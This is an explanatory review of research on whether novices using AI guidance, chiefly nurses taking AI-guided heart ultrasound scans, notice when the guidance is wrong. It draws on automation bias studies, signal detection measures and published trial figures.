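# Can novices guided by AI recognize when the guidance has gone wrong?

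## What catching a guide's mistake involves

Software can now take people through skilled work they have never learned. A nurse who has never used ultrasound can hold a probe to a patient's chest and follow on-screen arrows that show when to slide, tilt, rotate or hold it still. Once the software predicts that experts could use the clip, it records it automatically, a function called auto-capture. The nurse is a novice, which here means a person without training in the task at hand, even if trained in something else. The arrows and the automatic recording are guidance, which means AI output that indicates what to do next or whether what a person has done is good enough. Beginners who ask an AI for code and patients who ask a chatbot about a symptom are in much the same position.

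Suppose one of the arrows is wrong. A sonographer, a specialist in taking ultrasound images, would see the picture getting worse, but the nurse would miss this sign because she does not know what the picture should look like. She could still notice if the arrows contradict each other within a few seconds, or keep pointing left after the probe has reached the edge of the chest. A colleague may also happen to look over and notice the mistake. Days later, a cardiologist may call the patient back for another scan. This is outcome feedback, which is information received after the act about whether the result was right. It comes too late for the first scan, and in many jobs people never receive it.

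### Four ways for guidance to be wrong

A guidance error occurs when following the guidance leads to a worse result than a competent person would reach. The simplest kind is a wrong arrow, which may also be the easiest to notice because the nurse acts on it and can watch what happens next. It is harder to notice a false approval, in which the AI accepts work that experts reject, such as when auto-capture records a clip that no cardiologist can read. Approval is also the signal to stop, so the nurse lifts the probe just when she needs to look again.

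Guidance can also be missing when the person needs it. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. Still, the readers were specialists, and they seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

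In the remaining case, the AI is used on a patient or task it was not built for, perhaps a patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest. Ideally, the software would abstain, meaning it would decline to guide when unsure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on machine learning in medicine, warns that a usually reliable system may instead respond to an unfamiliar input with a confident but wrong prediction of low cancer risk, and that a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

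Some failures do not show in any single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinical expertise does not help much with such failures because, as Sánchez points out, clinicians see the alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from that how well the model performs across a population.

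### Suspecting, checking, acting

To catch an error, the nurse has to do more than feel uneasy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false answers from AI systems, separates three steps. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing it with another source. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides. The review also separates trying to verify an answer from succeeding, because a person can check and still miss the error. The nurse might compare her picture with one on a printed card, fail to see the difference, and carry on more confident than before.

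To be of much use, a check should be independent, meaning that it tests the result without relying on the same AI. Asking the AI whether it is sure is not an independent check.

People can know that a warning needs confirmation and still act on it without any. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), researchers programmed a flight simulator's alert system to announce an engine fire that did not exist. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

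Suspicion can also arise and lead nowhere. Among the studies that Blanchard and colleagues cover is one by Liu and colleagues, who injected plausible falsehoods into a language model's replies and logged what 77 people did with them. One habit that marked the heavy over-reliers was accepting the false information despite hesitating over it. (Overreliance is following AI output when it is wrong.)

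Most research records only the last step, reliance. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. If a novice follows a wrong arrow, a study that records only reliance cannot show whether she never doubted it, doubted it but had no way to check, or checked and misread the result. The first problem would call for a warning, the second for another instrument, and the third for training.

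The review also distinguishes two sources of suspicion. The output may look implausible or inconsistent, or the user may know that a certain type of content, such as figures or citations, is often wrong. A novice may not know enough to find an answer implausible, but could learn from one sentence where a system tends to fail. Such descriptions improved error detection in a study across three domains, whereas general warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. No study in the review compared riskier with safer types of content in the same experiment, so the second source of suspicion remains largely an assumption.

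### Why good results say little

Two rates describe how well a person catches errors in guidance. The catch rate is the share of errors the person notices, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct guidance the person wrongly rejects. Both come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about distinguishing signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI. Neither rate can be determined from the quality of the finished work.

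In a hypothetical test, four novices each receive guidance on the same 100 scans, and the guidance is wrong for six of them. Each novice's score is how often they are right to accept or reject the guidance.

| What the novice does | Errors caught (of 6) | Good guidance rejected (of 94) | Right judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Rejects half of the wrong guidance and a tenth of the right | 3 | about 9 | about 88 |
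| Catches every error but rejects a tenth of the right guidance | 6 | about 9 | about 91 |
| Rejects half of everything, by coin toss | 3 | 47 | 50 |

The novice who accepts everything has the best score but would never notice an error. Even the novice who catches all six errors scores lower, because good guidance is so much more common than bad that a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong rejections than caught errors. If guidance is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a person has catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of right judgements is *ec* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). Accepting everything gives 1 − *e*, so scrutiny raises the score only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example, a novice who catches three errors has to reject fewer than three good scans to score higher than one who accepts everything.

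A trial in which guided nurses produce heart scans as good as specialists' can show that the guidance is good, but the nurses could get that result even if they caught none of the guide's mistakes.

The score weights all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally serious. A needless repeat scan may take five minutes, while a missed heart problem can be far more serious. With the numbers above, once a missed error is a little over three times as bad as a false alarm, the novice who catches three errors and rejects about nine good scans does better than the one who accepts everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that how readily a person should reject depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

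Counting catches alone is no better than counting good results, because the coin-tosser in the table catches as many errors as the careful novice. Signal detection theory separates them by a measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The careful novice has a *d′* of about 1.3 and the coin-tosser has zero. A second quantity, the criterion, measures how much evidence a person requires before rejecting anything. Peh and colleagues write that a test that scores only catches "rewards suspicion", so they place true but surprising statements beside the false ones and count how many of the true ones people change.

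Six errors are also too few to measure a novice's catch rate precisely. A novice who catches three of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Researchers therefore use seeded errors, which are mistakes they put into the guidance on purpose so that they can count how often people catch them. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the deception. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. Seeding also makes errors more frequent than they are in working systems, and people may respond differently to a guide that fails often.

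Experiments confirm that an overall score can hide how poorly people tell right advice from wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions and separated this ability from people's general readiness to accept advice. (They count a "hit" the other way round, as right advice accepted.) In one dataset, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Alone they were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They were poor at telling its good advice from its bad, and because they were nearly guessing on their own, they would have scored higher by accepting more of its advice without scrutiny.

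Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found that similar accuracy can hide differences in how people make judgments. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they answered that the theme was there, and so made a different mix of mistakes. The experiment did not measure how many of the AI's errors people caught.

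### Automation bias

Concern about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, began in aviation. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias takes two forms. People make commission errors when they act on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Medical researchers later found the same pattern in people using software that supports clinical decisions.

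*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulator experiment that closely resembles the 100-scan example. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aided students were told that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six.

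The aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses on average against 83.68 for the unaided. Yet of the six events on which the aid was silent they missed 2.44, where the unaided students missed 0.18. And they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. In the terms used above, their catch rate was about 59% for missing guidance and 35% for wrong instructions, inside a performance that any comparison of totals would have scored as a success. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the accuracy on the silent events, which does not fit the report's own averages. Aviation Today gives a miss rate of 41%, which does.)

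The students missed most of the wrong directives even though they underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Too much trust in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the problem was a failure to check, since the students had doubts about the aid and still didn't look at the perfectly accurate instrument in front of them.

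### Should novices do worse than experts?

We might expect novices to be bad at catching a guide's mistakes because they lack the knowledge needed to notice them. The nurse cannot see that a heart view is off by twenty degrees if she has never learned the view. Some evidence supports this expectation. In Benk and Miller's puzzle, people with more task knowledge were better at telling real themes from false ones. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, the most experienced resisted them best, though far from completely.

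Novices may also be less able to check the AI's guidance against their own judgment. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people whose first answer was right kept it in 80% of the cases where the AI wrongly disagreed, while people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. This reluctance to switch protects people from wrong advice when they have already formed an answer, but a nurse who follows the guide's arrows usually hasn't formed one.

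The failures of experts give reason to expect the opposite. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of experiments, reports automation bias in both naive and expert participants. It links the problem to attention, since people watch a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their time, and it reports that simple practice does not fix the problem. Knowledge also did not protect Benk and Miller's participants from the shift in how much evidence they wanted, although these were lay people who differed in their knowledge of a puzzle, not professionals. On this view, novices' ignorance matters less than it seems, and they may even have an advantage because they have not learned, over thousands of uneventful cases, that the machine is nearly always right.

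The NASA-funded experiment gives the best support for this second view. Its students were novices, but they needed no expertise to spot the signs of error. After a short training, those without the aid caught 97% of the events that the aid failed to flag for the others, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the aided students missed them. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that neither an instruction to verify every directive nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced errors. Explaining the two forms of automation bias beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

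But a gauge in a red zone is an unusually clear sign, and most of what a novice could notice is weaker. Suppose the arrows jitter in half of the scans where the guidance is wrong and in a tenth of those where it is right. When the nurse sees jitter, the chance of an error rises from 6% to about 24%, so the guidance is still three times as likely to be right as wrong. Throwing it out would usually be a mistake, but if the stakes are high, so would carrying on as if nothing had happened. She needs an independent check that she can read. Without one, a novice who notices every available sign may still have good reason to follow the arrow.

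## Nurses guided by software through a heart scan

Software that guides nurses through a heart scan already exists. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Caption Guidance, which the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes as the first AI software with FDA authorization to guide people in real time as they take medical images. Researchers have since tested this and similar systems with beginners and had specialists grade the clips. We can use their figures to roughly count the false approvals, but it is much harder to find out how many of these the nurses noticed.

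### How the software steers the probe

A heart scan consists of standard views, each a slice through the heart from a set spot on the chest. To get one, the nurse has to put the probe in the right place and hold it at the right angle. Position and angle take three numbers each to describe, so finding a view is a search in six dimensions.

Sonographers find the right view by looking at the image and knowing which way to move the probe. To build a model that could do the same, the developers had 15 registered sonographers scan people with different builds and heart conditions. Narang, Bae and Hong (2021) report in *Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms* that these scans produced more than five million data points on where the probe was and what the image looked like. Sonographers and cardiologists then added about 500,000 labels for the quality of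 an image or for a probe movement that would improve it.

The trained model uses the live ultrasound image to estimate whether the image is good enough for diagnosis, how far the probe is from its ideal position, and which movement would bring it closer. It chooses from 81 movements, such as turning the probe slowly counter-clockwise, and the display updates ten times a second. The probe has no position sensor, so the model relies only on the image.

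For each of ten views, the screen first shows the nurse roughly where to start on the chest and what the finished picture should look like. She moves the probe and watches a quality meter, which rises as she gets closer to the target. When the model recognizes something in the picture, the screen also shows an instruction for moving the probe. Auto-capture saves the clip once the meter has stayed above a threshold for two seconds. If that hasn't happened within two minutes, she can save the best two seconds so far and go on to the next view, or keep trying. After the tenth view, a summary page shows all the clips, and she can record any of them again.

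Raising the threshold keeps out more poor clips but also rejects more good ones. The developers of Caption Guidance set theirs high so that nearly everything auto-capture records would be usable, and accepted that it would pass over many clips that experts could have read. An automatic recording is therefore good evidence that a clip is usable, but a nurse cannot infer much from the lack of one.

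She may also think the meter confirms the arrows, because it usually rises when she follows them. But both come from the same model and the same image, so the rise is not an independent check. If the model mistook one view for another, the arrows could lead her to the wrong slice of the heart while the meter kept rising.

The example picture on the screen doesn't have this weakness, because it stays the same however the model interprets the live image. Comparing the two would give a nurse an independent check throughout the scan, but making that comparison is a large part of the skill she lacks. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Evaluating Transthoracic Echocardiographic Imaging* describes determining whether an image is the right slice as a significant challenge for beginners.

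### About 70 false approvals

In the main trial of Caption Guidance, at two US hospitals, eight nurses without ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients. A sonographer scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without guidance. Five cardiologists then independently judged whether each exam was good enough to assess particular parts of the heart.

Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* (2020), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, reports that the nurses' exams were good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients. The figure was the same for how well that chamber pumped and for whether there was fluid around the heart, and 92.5% for the size of the right ventricle. The trial's success depended on these four questions, and the target was 80%. The nurses did less well on the secondary questions. Their exams were good enough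 to assess the tricuspid valve in 83.3% of cases and the inferior vena cava, the large vein that brings blood back from the lower body, in 57.5%.

These percentages are for whole exams, which can pass with some bad clips because several views can show the same chamber. The share of usable clips ranged from 92.9% for the best view to 59.2% for the view of the vena cava. Across all ten views, about 1,875 of 2,400 clips (78%) were usable.

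The nurses recorded 46.2% of their clips by auto-capture, and the cardiologists rated 93.8% of these automatic clips usable. If the nurses recorded nearly all of the 2,400 clips, about 1,109 were automatic, and the software accepted about 69 that the experts rejected, or nearly nine for each nurse. About 525 clips overall were unusable or missing, and for most of them, about 455, the software had never signalled that the picture was good enough.

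Some of the 70 were probably borderline. The cardiologists often disagreed. All five agreed on whether an exam was good enough to judge the size of the right ventricle for only 60% of the nurses' exams and 73% of the sonographers'. Another panel might have rejected a partly different set of clips.

The nurses could have caught these errors on the summary page, so the 70 are the ones they left uncorrected. To calculate a catch rate, we would also need to know how many faulty automatic clips they noticed and replaced. For example, if they replaced another 70, they caught half. The trial's supplement describes the summary page but doesn't report how often nurses recorded a view again.

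Skill may matter here. In a smaller study, sonographers scanned 50 patients with Caption Guidance, and three cardiologists rated 97.85% of the auto-captured clips usable. About 2% were therefore unusable, compared with about 6% of the nurses' auto-captured clips. Perhaps sonographers who see a poor picture move the probe before the two seconds are up, so the software never wrongly approves it. But the two studies had different patients and graders, and the sonographers may simply have given the software better pictures to choose from.

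The nurses also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. To avoid bias, the researchers kept nurses, sonographers and cardiologists from seeing one another's results, so a nurse could scan 30 patients without hearing whether any clip was readable. Practice with the software did not improve the nurses' results, though there was room for improvement. Narang and colleagues report that, across all the nurses, exams were sufficient to assess the size of the right ventricle in 95% of the first ten patients each nurse scanned, 90% of the next ten and 92.5% of the last ten.

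The trial set out to measure image quality, so none of this was a failing by its own standard. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that the 98.8% refers to whether experts found the images adequate for a few visual questions, not to diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes. The figure doesn't measure error detection either.

### Who pressed the record button

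A later trial comes closer to showing the nurse's own judgement, because it separates the clips by how they were recorded. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested HeartFocus, software from the French company DESKi. The trial closely followed the earlier design, with eight nurses, 240 patients, ten views and five cardiologists, who did not know whether a nurse or an expert had done the scan. The nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients. A clip counted as usable if at least three of the five cardiologists scored it at least three out of five.

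All of the nurses' exams were good enough for the four main questions. Results were again weakest for the vena cava: 78.3% of the nurses' exams were good enough to judge its size, compared with 98.3% of the experts' exams.

HeartFocus can record clips automatically, or the nurse can record them manually. If no clip has met the standard for automatic recording, a "best-effort" function similar to the one in Caption Guidance saves the best clip so far. The nurses recorded 2,362 of the 2,400 clips the trial called for and could not record the view at all for the other 38. The numbers of clips in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages in the two trials.

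| Trial and way of recording | Clips | Usable | Unusable clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption Guidance, automatic | 1,109 | 93.8% | 69 |
| HeartFocus, automatic | 1,592 | 99.7% | 5 |
| HeartFocus, best effort | 503 | 93.9% | 31 |
| HeartFocus, manual | 267 | 40.5% | 159 |

The nurses recorded about 159 of the 194 unusable clips in the HeartFocus trial manually, on their own initiative. Manual clips made up 11.3% of all recordings and about 82% of the unusable ones. Most manual clips were unusable, but this does not necessarily mean that the nurses could not tell a good picture from a bad one.

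The numbers don't show that, though. Trost and colleagues do not say when a nurse would record manually. But the software already offered a best-effort clip when the automatic standard was out of reach, so nurses probably recorded manually when the software had found nothing good. If so, the manual clips come from the hardest patients and views, and a sonographer might have struggled with some of them too. Comparing them with the automatic clips would then be somewhat unfair to the nurses.

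The protocol also asked for a clip of each of the ten views, so an unusable manual clip doesn't show whether the nurse recognized the error. She may have believed the picture was fine, or she may have seen that it was hopeless and recorded it anyway to complete the set. The usable manual clips, of which there were about 108, are just as hard to interpret. The nurse may have recognized a good picture that the software failed to detect, or she may have been lucky.

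Asking the nurses one more question about each clip, whether they thought the cardiologists could use it, would have distinguished these cases. If the nurses had answered before the cardiologists graded the clips, the trial would have had more than two thousand judgements from which to calculate a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

Even this would have revealed little about false approvals, because HeartFocus produced only five in the whole trial. That is less than one per nurse, too few to estimate how often nurses catch them. When errors are this rare, it is also hard for a nurse to improve on the software's judgements by checking its approvals. By the formula in the previous section, a nurse who caught half of the false approvals would get more judgements right than one who accepted everything only if she rejected fewer than about one good clip in 660. At Caption Guidance's error rate,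 the limit would be one in 30. A nurse using a system like HeartFocus therefore does better to focus on the clips that the software has not approved. To study whether she notices the rare false approval, researchers would have to introduce errors deliberately, for instance by having the software occasionally accept a poor view while she scans a healthy volunteer.

The trial had no group of nurses scanning without guidance, as Trost and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show how much of the quality came from the software. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance for ultrasound, cites randomized trials in which guided beginners scanned faster or got better images.

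### Which patients, and whose money

Unusual anatomy is an obvious reason guidance might go wrong. In the HeartFocus trial, Trost and colleagues excluded people with known anatomical conditions that would limit one or more views, such as a chest deformity or a missing lung. They also recruited nobody from intensive care or emergency departments. These choices are reasonable in a first test of whether nurses can get good images, but they remove some of the cases in which a nurse would most need to notice that the arrows are wrong.

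In the Caption Guidance trial, the nurses' exams were also less reliable in heavier patients. They were good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle in all patients with a body mass index under 25, but in only 85% of those at 30 or above. Trost and colleagues, however, found no significant differences by weight. Such figures, together with the poor results for the vena cava in both trials, could give a novice the second kind of suspicion described earlier, which comes from knowing where a system tends to fail. A novice can remember that one view is bad four times in ten without any training in ultrasound.

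Other trials have reported similarly high image quality. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists scanned the lungs of 176 people with shortness of breath. Software automatically captured images from eight zones of the chest. Five experts judged 98.3% of the exams to be of diagnostic quality, which was not significantly different from the rate for lung ultrasound specialists. Image quality was again the primary endpoint.

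*Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (Baugh, 2026) reports on nine novices who scanned 159 patients after eight hours of training. According to AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, the novices included nurses and medical students and worked at three academic medical centres. Experts found 97.7% of 954 images usable, and every novice reached an acceptable average score. The learning curve in the title tracks image scores, so it shows how well the novices did with the guidance switched on. Testing whether they also got better at recognizing a bad image would require them to grade images too. Good images did not settle every diagnosis. The experts could reliably rule out a weak left ventricle, at 99.4%, but agreement fell to 80.7% on whether part of the heart wall was moving abnormally.

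Results can be much worse away from large hospitals. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* covers 181 people in two small towns and four remote communities in Australia. The novices had online material, a day in the laboratory and online mentoring, but only 78% of the images they took from beside the breastbone were usable, and only 52% of those from the tip of the heart. The study does not isolate a cause, and the patients and equipment may have differed as much as the setting did. But developers often promote guided scanning for places without a sonographer, where a nurse is also least likely to have a colleague who would notice a mistake.

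Most of the funding comes from organizations that stand to gain. DESKi funded the HeartFocus trial with help from a French government grant. Four of the paper's authors are DESKi employees, and two of those are co-founders who own part of the company. Caption Health, which makes Caption Guidance, included its trial in its FDA application, and its representatives trained the nurses. This is normal for medical devices, and blinded graders make it hard to inflate the share of usable clips. Sponsors are more likely to influence the choice of research question. A company needs evidence that its product yields good images, and has less reason to fund a count of the mistakes its users overlook.

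### Experts as a safety net

Neither Caption Guidance nor HeartFocus is meant to replace the cardiologist who interprets the scan. If a nurse submits an unreadable clip that was wrongly approved, the cardiologist will notice and can order another scan, which protects the patient but causes a delay. The cardiologist's review is less clearly helpful when a clip is readable but misleading.

Narang and colleagues compared nurses' exams with sonographers' exams of the same patients. For 232 patients, both exams were good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, and the cardiologists' verdicts on the two agreed in 95.7% of cases. But most of these patients had a normal ventricle. The sonographer's exam showed an enlarged ventricle in 27 patients, and the cardiologists rated eight of those as normal or borderline on the nurse's exam. The sonographer's exam showed an enlarged left atrium,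 one of the heart's upper chambers, in 52 patients, and in 18 of them the atrium appeared normal on the nurse's exam.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, because cardiologists can reach different verdicts on similar pictures. If that were the only cause, enlargements should be missed on the nurse's exam about as often as they are seen only on that exam. For the left ventricle, eight were missed and one was seen only on the nurse's exam, and for the left atrium the counts were 18 and eight. The right ventricle showed the opposite pattern, with one missed and five seen only on the nurse's exam. These counts are too small to establish that guided scans hide disease. They do show that an expert's approval of the picture doesn't guarantee a correct finding, so even a nurse who had learned to predict that approval perfectly would have accepted these exams.

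Newer systems also use AI to interpret scans, so that experts review only a fraction of them. Kane, Borgeson and colleagues, in *Smarter FoCUS*, tested such a system on 496 adults. The operators had no clinical or imaging experience and took a four-hour workshop. Hodson (2026), in *Peer-Reviewed Study*, identifies them as students. Guidance from the company UltraSight helped them take the images, usually within four or five minutes, and software from the Mayo Clinic then checked for a weakly pumping left ventricle. Experts reviewed only the scans that the software found abnormal or could not interpret, which made up 15.1% of the total, or about 75 patients.

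This two-step process correctly classified 96.2% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and 95.4% of healthy ones (its specificity). These percentages are consistent with 25 sick patients found, one missed, and 21 false alarms. In a second group of 344 people, the sensitivity was 100% and the specificity 99.4%. These results are impressive for a way to screen many people with few experts, but the first group had so few sick patients that one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by almost four percentage points.

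Expert review can miss some guidance errors. The expert judges scans independently of the AI but sees only those in which the AI reports a problem, and about 420 of the 496 scans were accepted on the AI's reading alone. If the guidance led a student to a clear but misleading view, on which a weak heart appears healthy, the software would report a normal heart and no expert would see the scan.

A larger study, "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Acquisition and Interpretation for Screening Aortic Stenosis" (JAMA Cardiology, 2026), used the same approach to look for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Nine research staff without clinical or ultrasound experience took the images after four hours of training, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI-assisted approach helps novice users capture heart ultrasound images, identify aortic stenosis*. A summary by Yesil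 (2026), *AI Guides Novices to Spot Aortic Stenosis*, describes them as nurses and medical assistants, but Mayo ran the study and is more likely to be right. Mayo has a financial interest in the technology.

The software could analyze 96.6% of 1,302 examinations. It correctly identified 93% of the patients who had at least moderate stenosis and correctly ruled it out in 96% of those who did not. The figures were 95% and 97% on images taken by experienced sonographers, so the software was only slightly less accurate on the novices' images. But stenosis of this severity was uncommon in this group, and only 49.4% of the patients the software flagged had it.

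A specialist in heart imaging reviewed about 10% of the examinations. Yesil reports that this review raised the share of flags that were correct from 49.4% to 91.1%, which would spare many healthy people a full examination. But Mayo Clinic acknowledges that the combined approach missed some patients with stenosis, so the specialists evidently dismissed some correct flags. They face the same trade-off between catches and false alarms as the novices in the earlier table. They also had only the clips the novice had recorded, so when in doubt they could only ask for another scan, whereas a sonographer can tilt the probe and look again.

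Experts can also check every scan. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* describes a Heart2Miss programme for people with diabetes in which science graduates with four weeks of training scan patients with AI guidance. Experienced sonographers review the images and the AI's reports remotely, and an abnormal or incomplete scan leads to a full examination. This gives a sonographer a chance to catch a misleading normal result, but it takes a sonographer's time for every patient, whereas the student study needed an expert for one in seven.

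Neither arrangement counts the novice's own doubt as a reason to refer a scan. Kane and colleagues' students had the patient in front of them and watched the picture change as they moved the probe, so one of them might have felt that something was off even though the software reported a normal heart. A button for sending such a scan to an expert would be easy to add. It would also record every doubt, and the expert's verdict would show how often the doubts were justified.

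## Ultrasound studies in which guidance did not help beginners

The large heart-scan trials did not compare nurses with and without the software. In a small 2026 study, researchers at a medical school in Kalamazoo, Michigan, had the same trainees scan with the AI features on and off. Beginners took longer with the AI, and their images were not measurably better.

### Longer scans, similar images

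Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, tested AI guidance for capturing a standard view of all four chambers of the heart. The 14 novices (12 first-year emergency medicine residents and two medical students) had a ten-minute lecture and ten minutes of hands-on teaching. The ten "experienced" users were second- and third-year residents. Everyone scanned the same three people with and without the AI, in random order. The software labeled the parts of the heart, graded the image and suggested hand movements.

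Participants announced when they had the best view they could get, and did not know that anyone was timing them. Three doctors checked each clip without knowing whether the AI had been on. Novices took a median of 136 seconds with the AI and 75 without it. They got the right slice through the heart in 26% of clips with the AI and 17% without, and all the essential structures were visible in 57% of clips with the AI and 59% without. None of the differences in quality was significant. Experienced users got the right slice in 60% of clips with the AI and 37% without, a significant gain.

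The same team repeated the design in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026), again with 14 novices and ten experienced trainees. They scanned the right upper abdomen, where doctors look for internal bleeding after an injury. The software labeled organs and graded the image but suggested no movements. Across 143 recordings, novices took a median of 85 seconds with the AI and 53 without. They got the right slice in 54% of clips with it and 62% without, which was again not a significant difference. Experienced trainees were also slower with the AI. Their images did not improve, but they had little room to, since 93% of their unaided clips already showed all the essential structures.

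Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices lacked the hand skills to use the advice. A low grade doesn't much help someone who cannot tilt the probe a few degrees without losing the picture. They also think the grades encouraged people to keep trying for a better image, which would explain the extra time. Neither study measured hand skills, though, and the heart study found a weaker contrast between the groups than its title suggests. The share of clips with the right slice rose by 23 percentage points for experienced users and 9 for novices, but with so few clips, the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance.

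Another possible explanation matters more for whether novices can notice errors. With the AI on, the novices in the heart study declared themselves finished on the wrong slice about three times in four. Lenning and colleagues do not report what grade the software gave those clips. If the grades were high, the software wrongly approved the clips and the novices accepted the grades, a problem that better software would help with. If the grades were low, the software was right and the novices either could not improve the picture or did not believe the grade, in which case more practice would help.

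### Trials that found a benefit

Two randomized trials had better results. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025), 38 residents at Stanford received portable ultrasound devices to use on the wards for two weeks. Half of the devices had software that showed how to move the probe and rated the image. In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment* (Chiu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians who had never used ultrasound scanned the space between the liver and the right kidney. Half of them had software that graded the image and prompted them to hold the probe still once it was in the right position.

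| Study | Practice | Quality, AI group against comparison | Time, AI group against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenning and colleagues, heart | 20 minutes of teaching, three scans with AI | Right slice: 26% against 17% (not significant) | 136 against 75 seconds |
| Lenning and colleagues, abdomen | 20 minutes of teaching, three scans with AI | Right slice: 54% against 62% (not significant) | 85 against 53 seconds |
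| Chiu and colleagues, abdomen | Ten scans each during the trial | Acceptable to experts: 84% against 68% | About 14 seconds longer |
| Kumar and colleagues, heart | Two weeks, about five uses each | Median score for five views: 15 against 11 out of 25 | 152 against 266 seconds |

Kumar and colleagues tested everyone in the Stanford trial on another make of machine to see whether the skill carried over. The trial therefore measured mostly what people had learned from the guidance, whereas the Kalamazoo studies measured how much the guidance helps while it is in use. The residents without guidance learned almost nothing in two weeks. Their median time was 264 seconds at the start and 266 at the end, and their image score stayed at 11. The guided group's score rose from 13 to 15, so half of the final gap in quality was already there at the start, though that early difference was not significant.

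The residents decided when they had found each view, and those who had practiced with guidance finished sooner and got better images. They may have learned what a good image looks like, which would also help them notice a bad instruction, or they may only have become quicker at moving the probe. The researchers could have tested which by showing them other people's images and asking which were usable.

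The trauma-scan trial is harder to reconcile with the Kalamazoo results, because its task and type of aid were nearly the same as in the abdominal study. Experience with the software may explain part of the difference. Chiu and colleagues' operators each scanned ten people, and the AI slowed them mostly in the first few scans. (The paper prints the 14 seconds as an odds ratio, but it is a difference in time.) The trial was also larger, with 300 scans against the novices' 83, and its experts used a five-point scale, which could show smaller improvements than a yes-or-no rating. Residents also probably know more anatomy than emergency technicians, so they may have had less to gain from the software.

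The prompt to hold still may also have helped by giving beginners a clear signal to stop, but it could sometimes appear when the image is bad. In earlier testing, the underlying model sorted good images from bad with 94% accuracy. In the trial, experts rated 24 of the 150 guided scans below the acceptable level, but it is unknown how many of those 24 followed a prompt to hold still.

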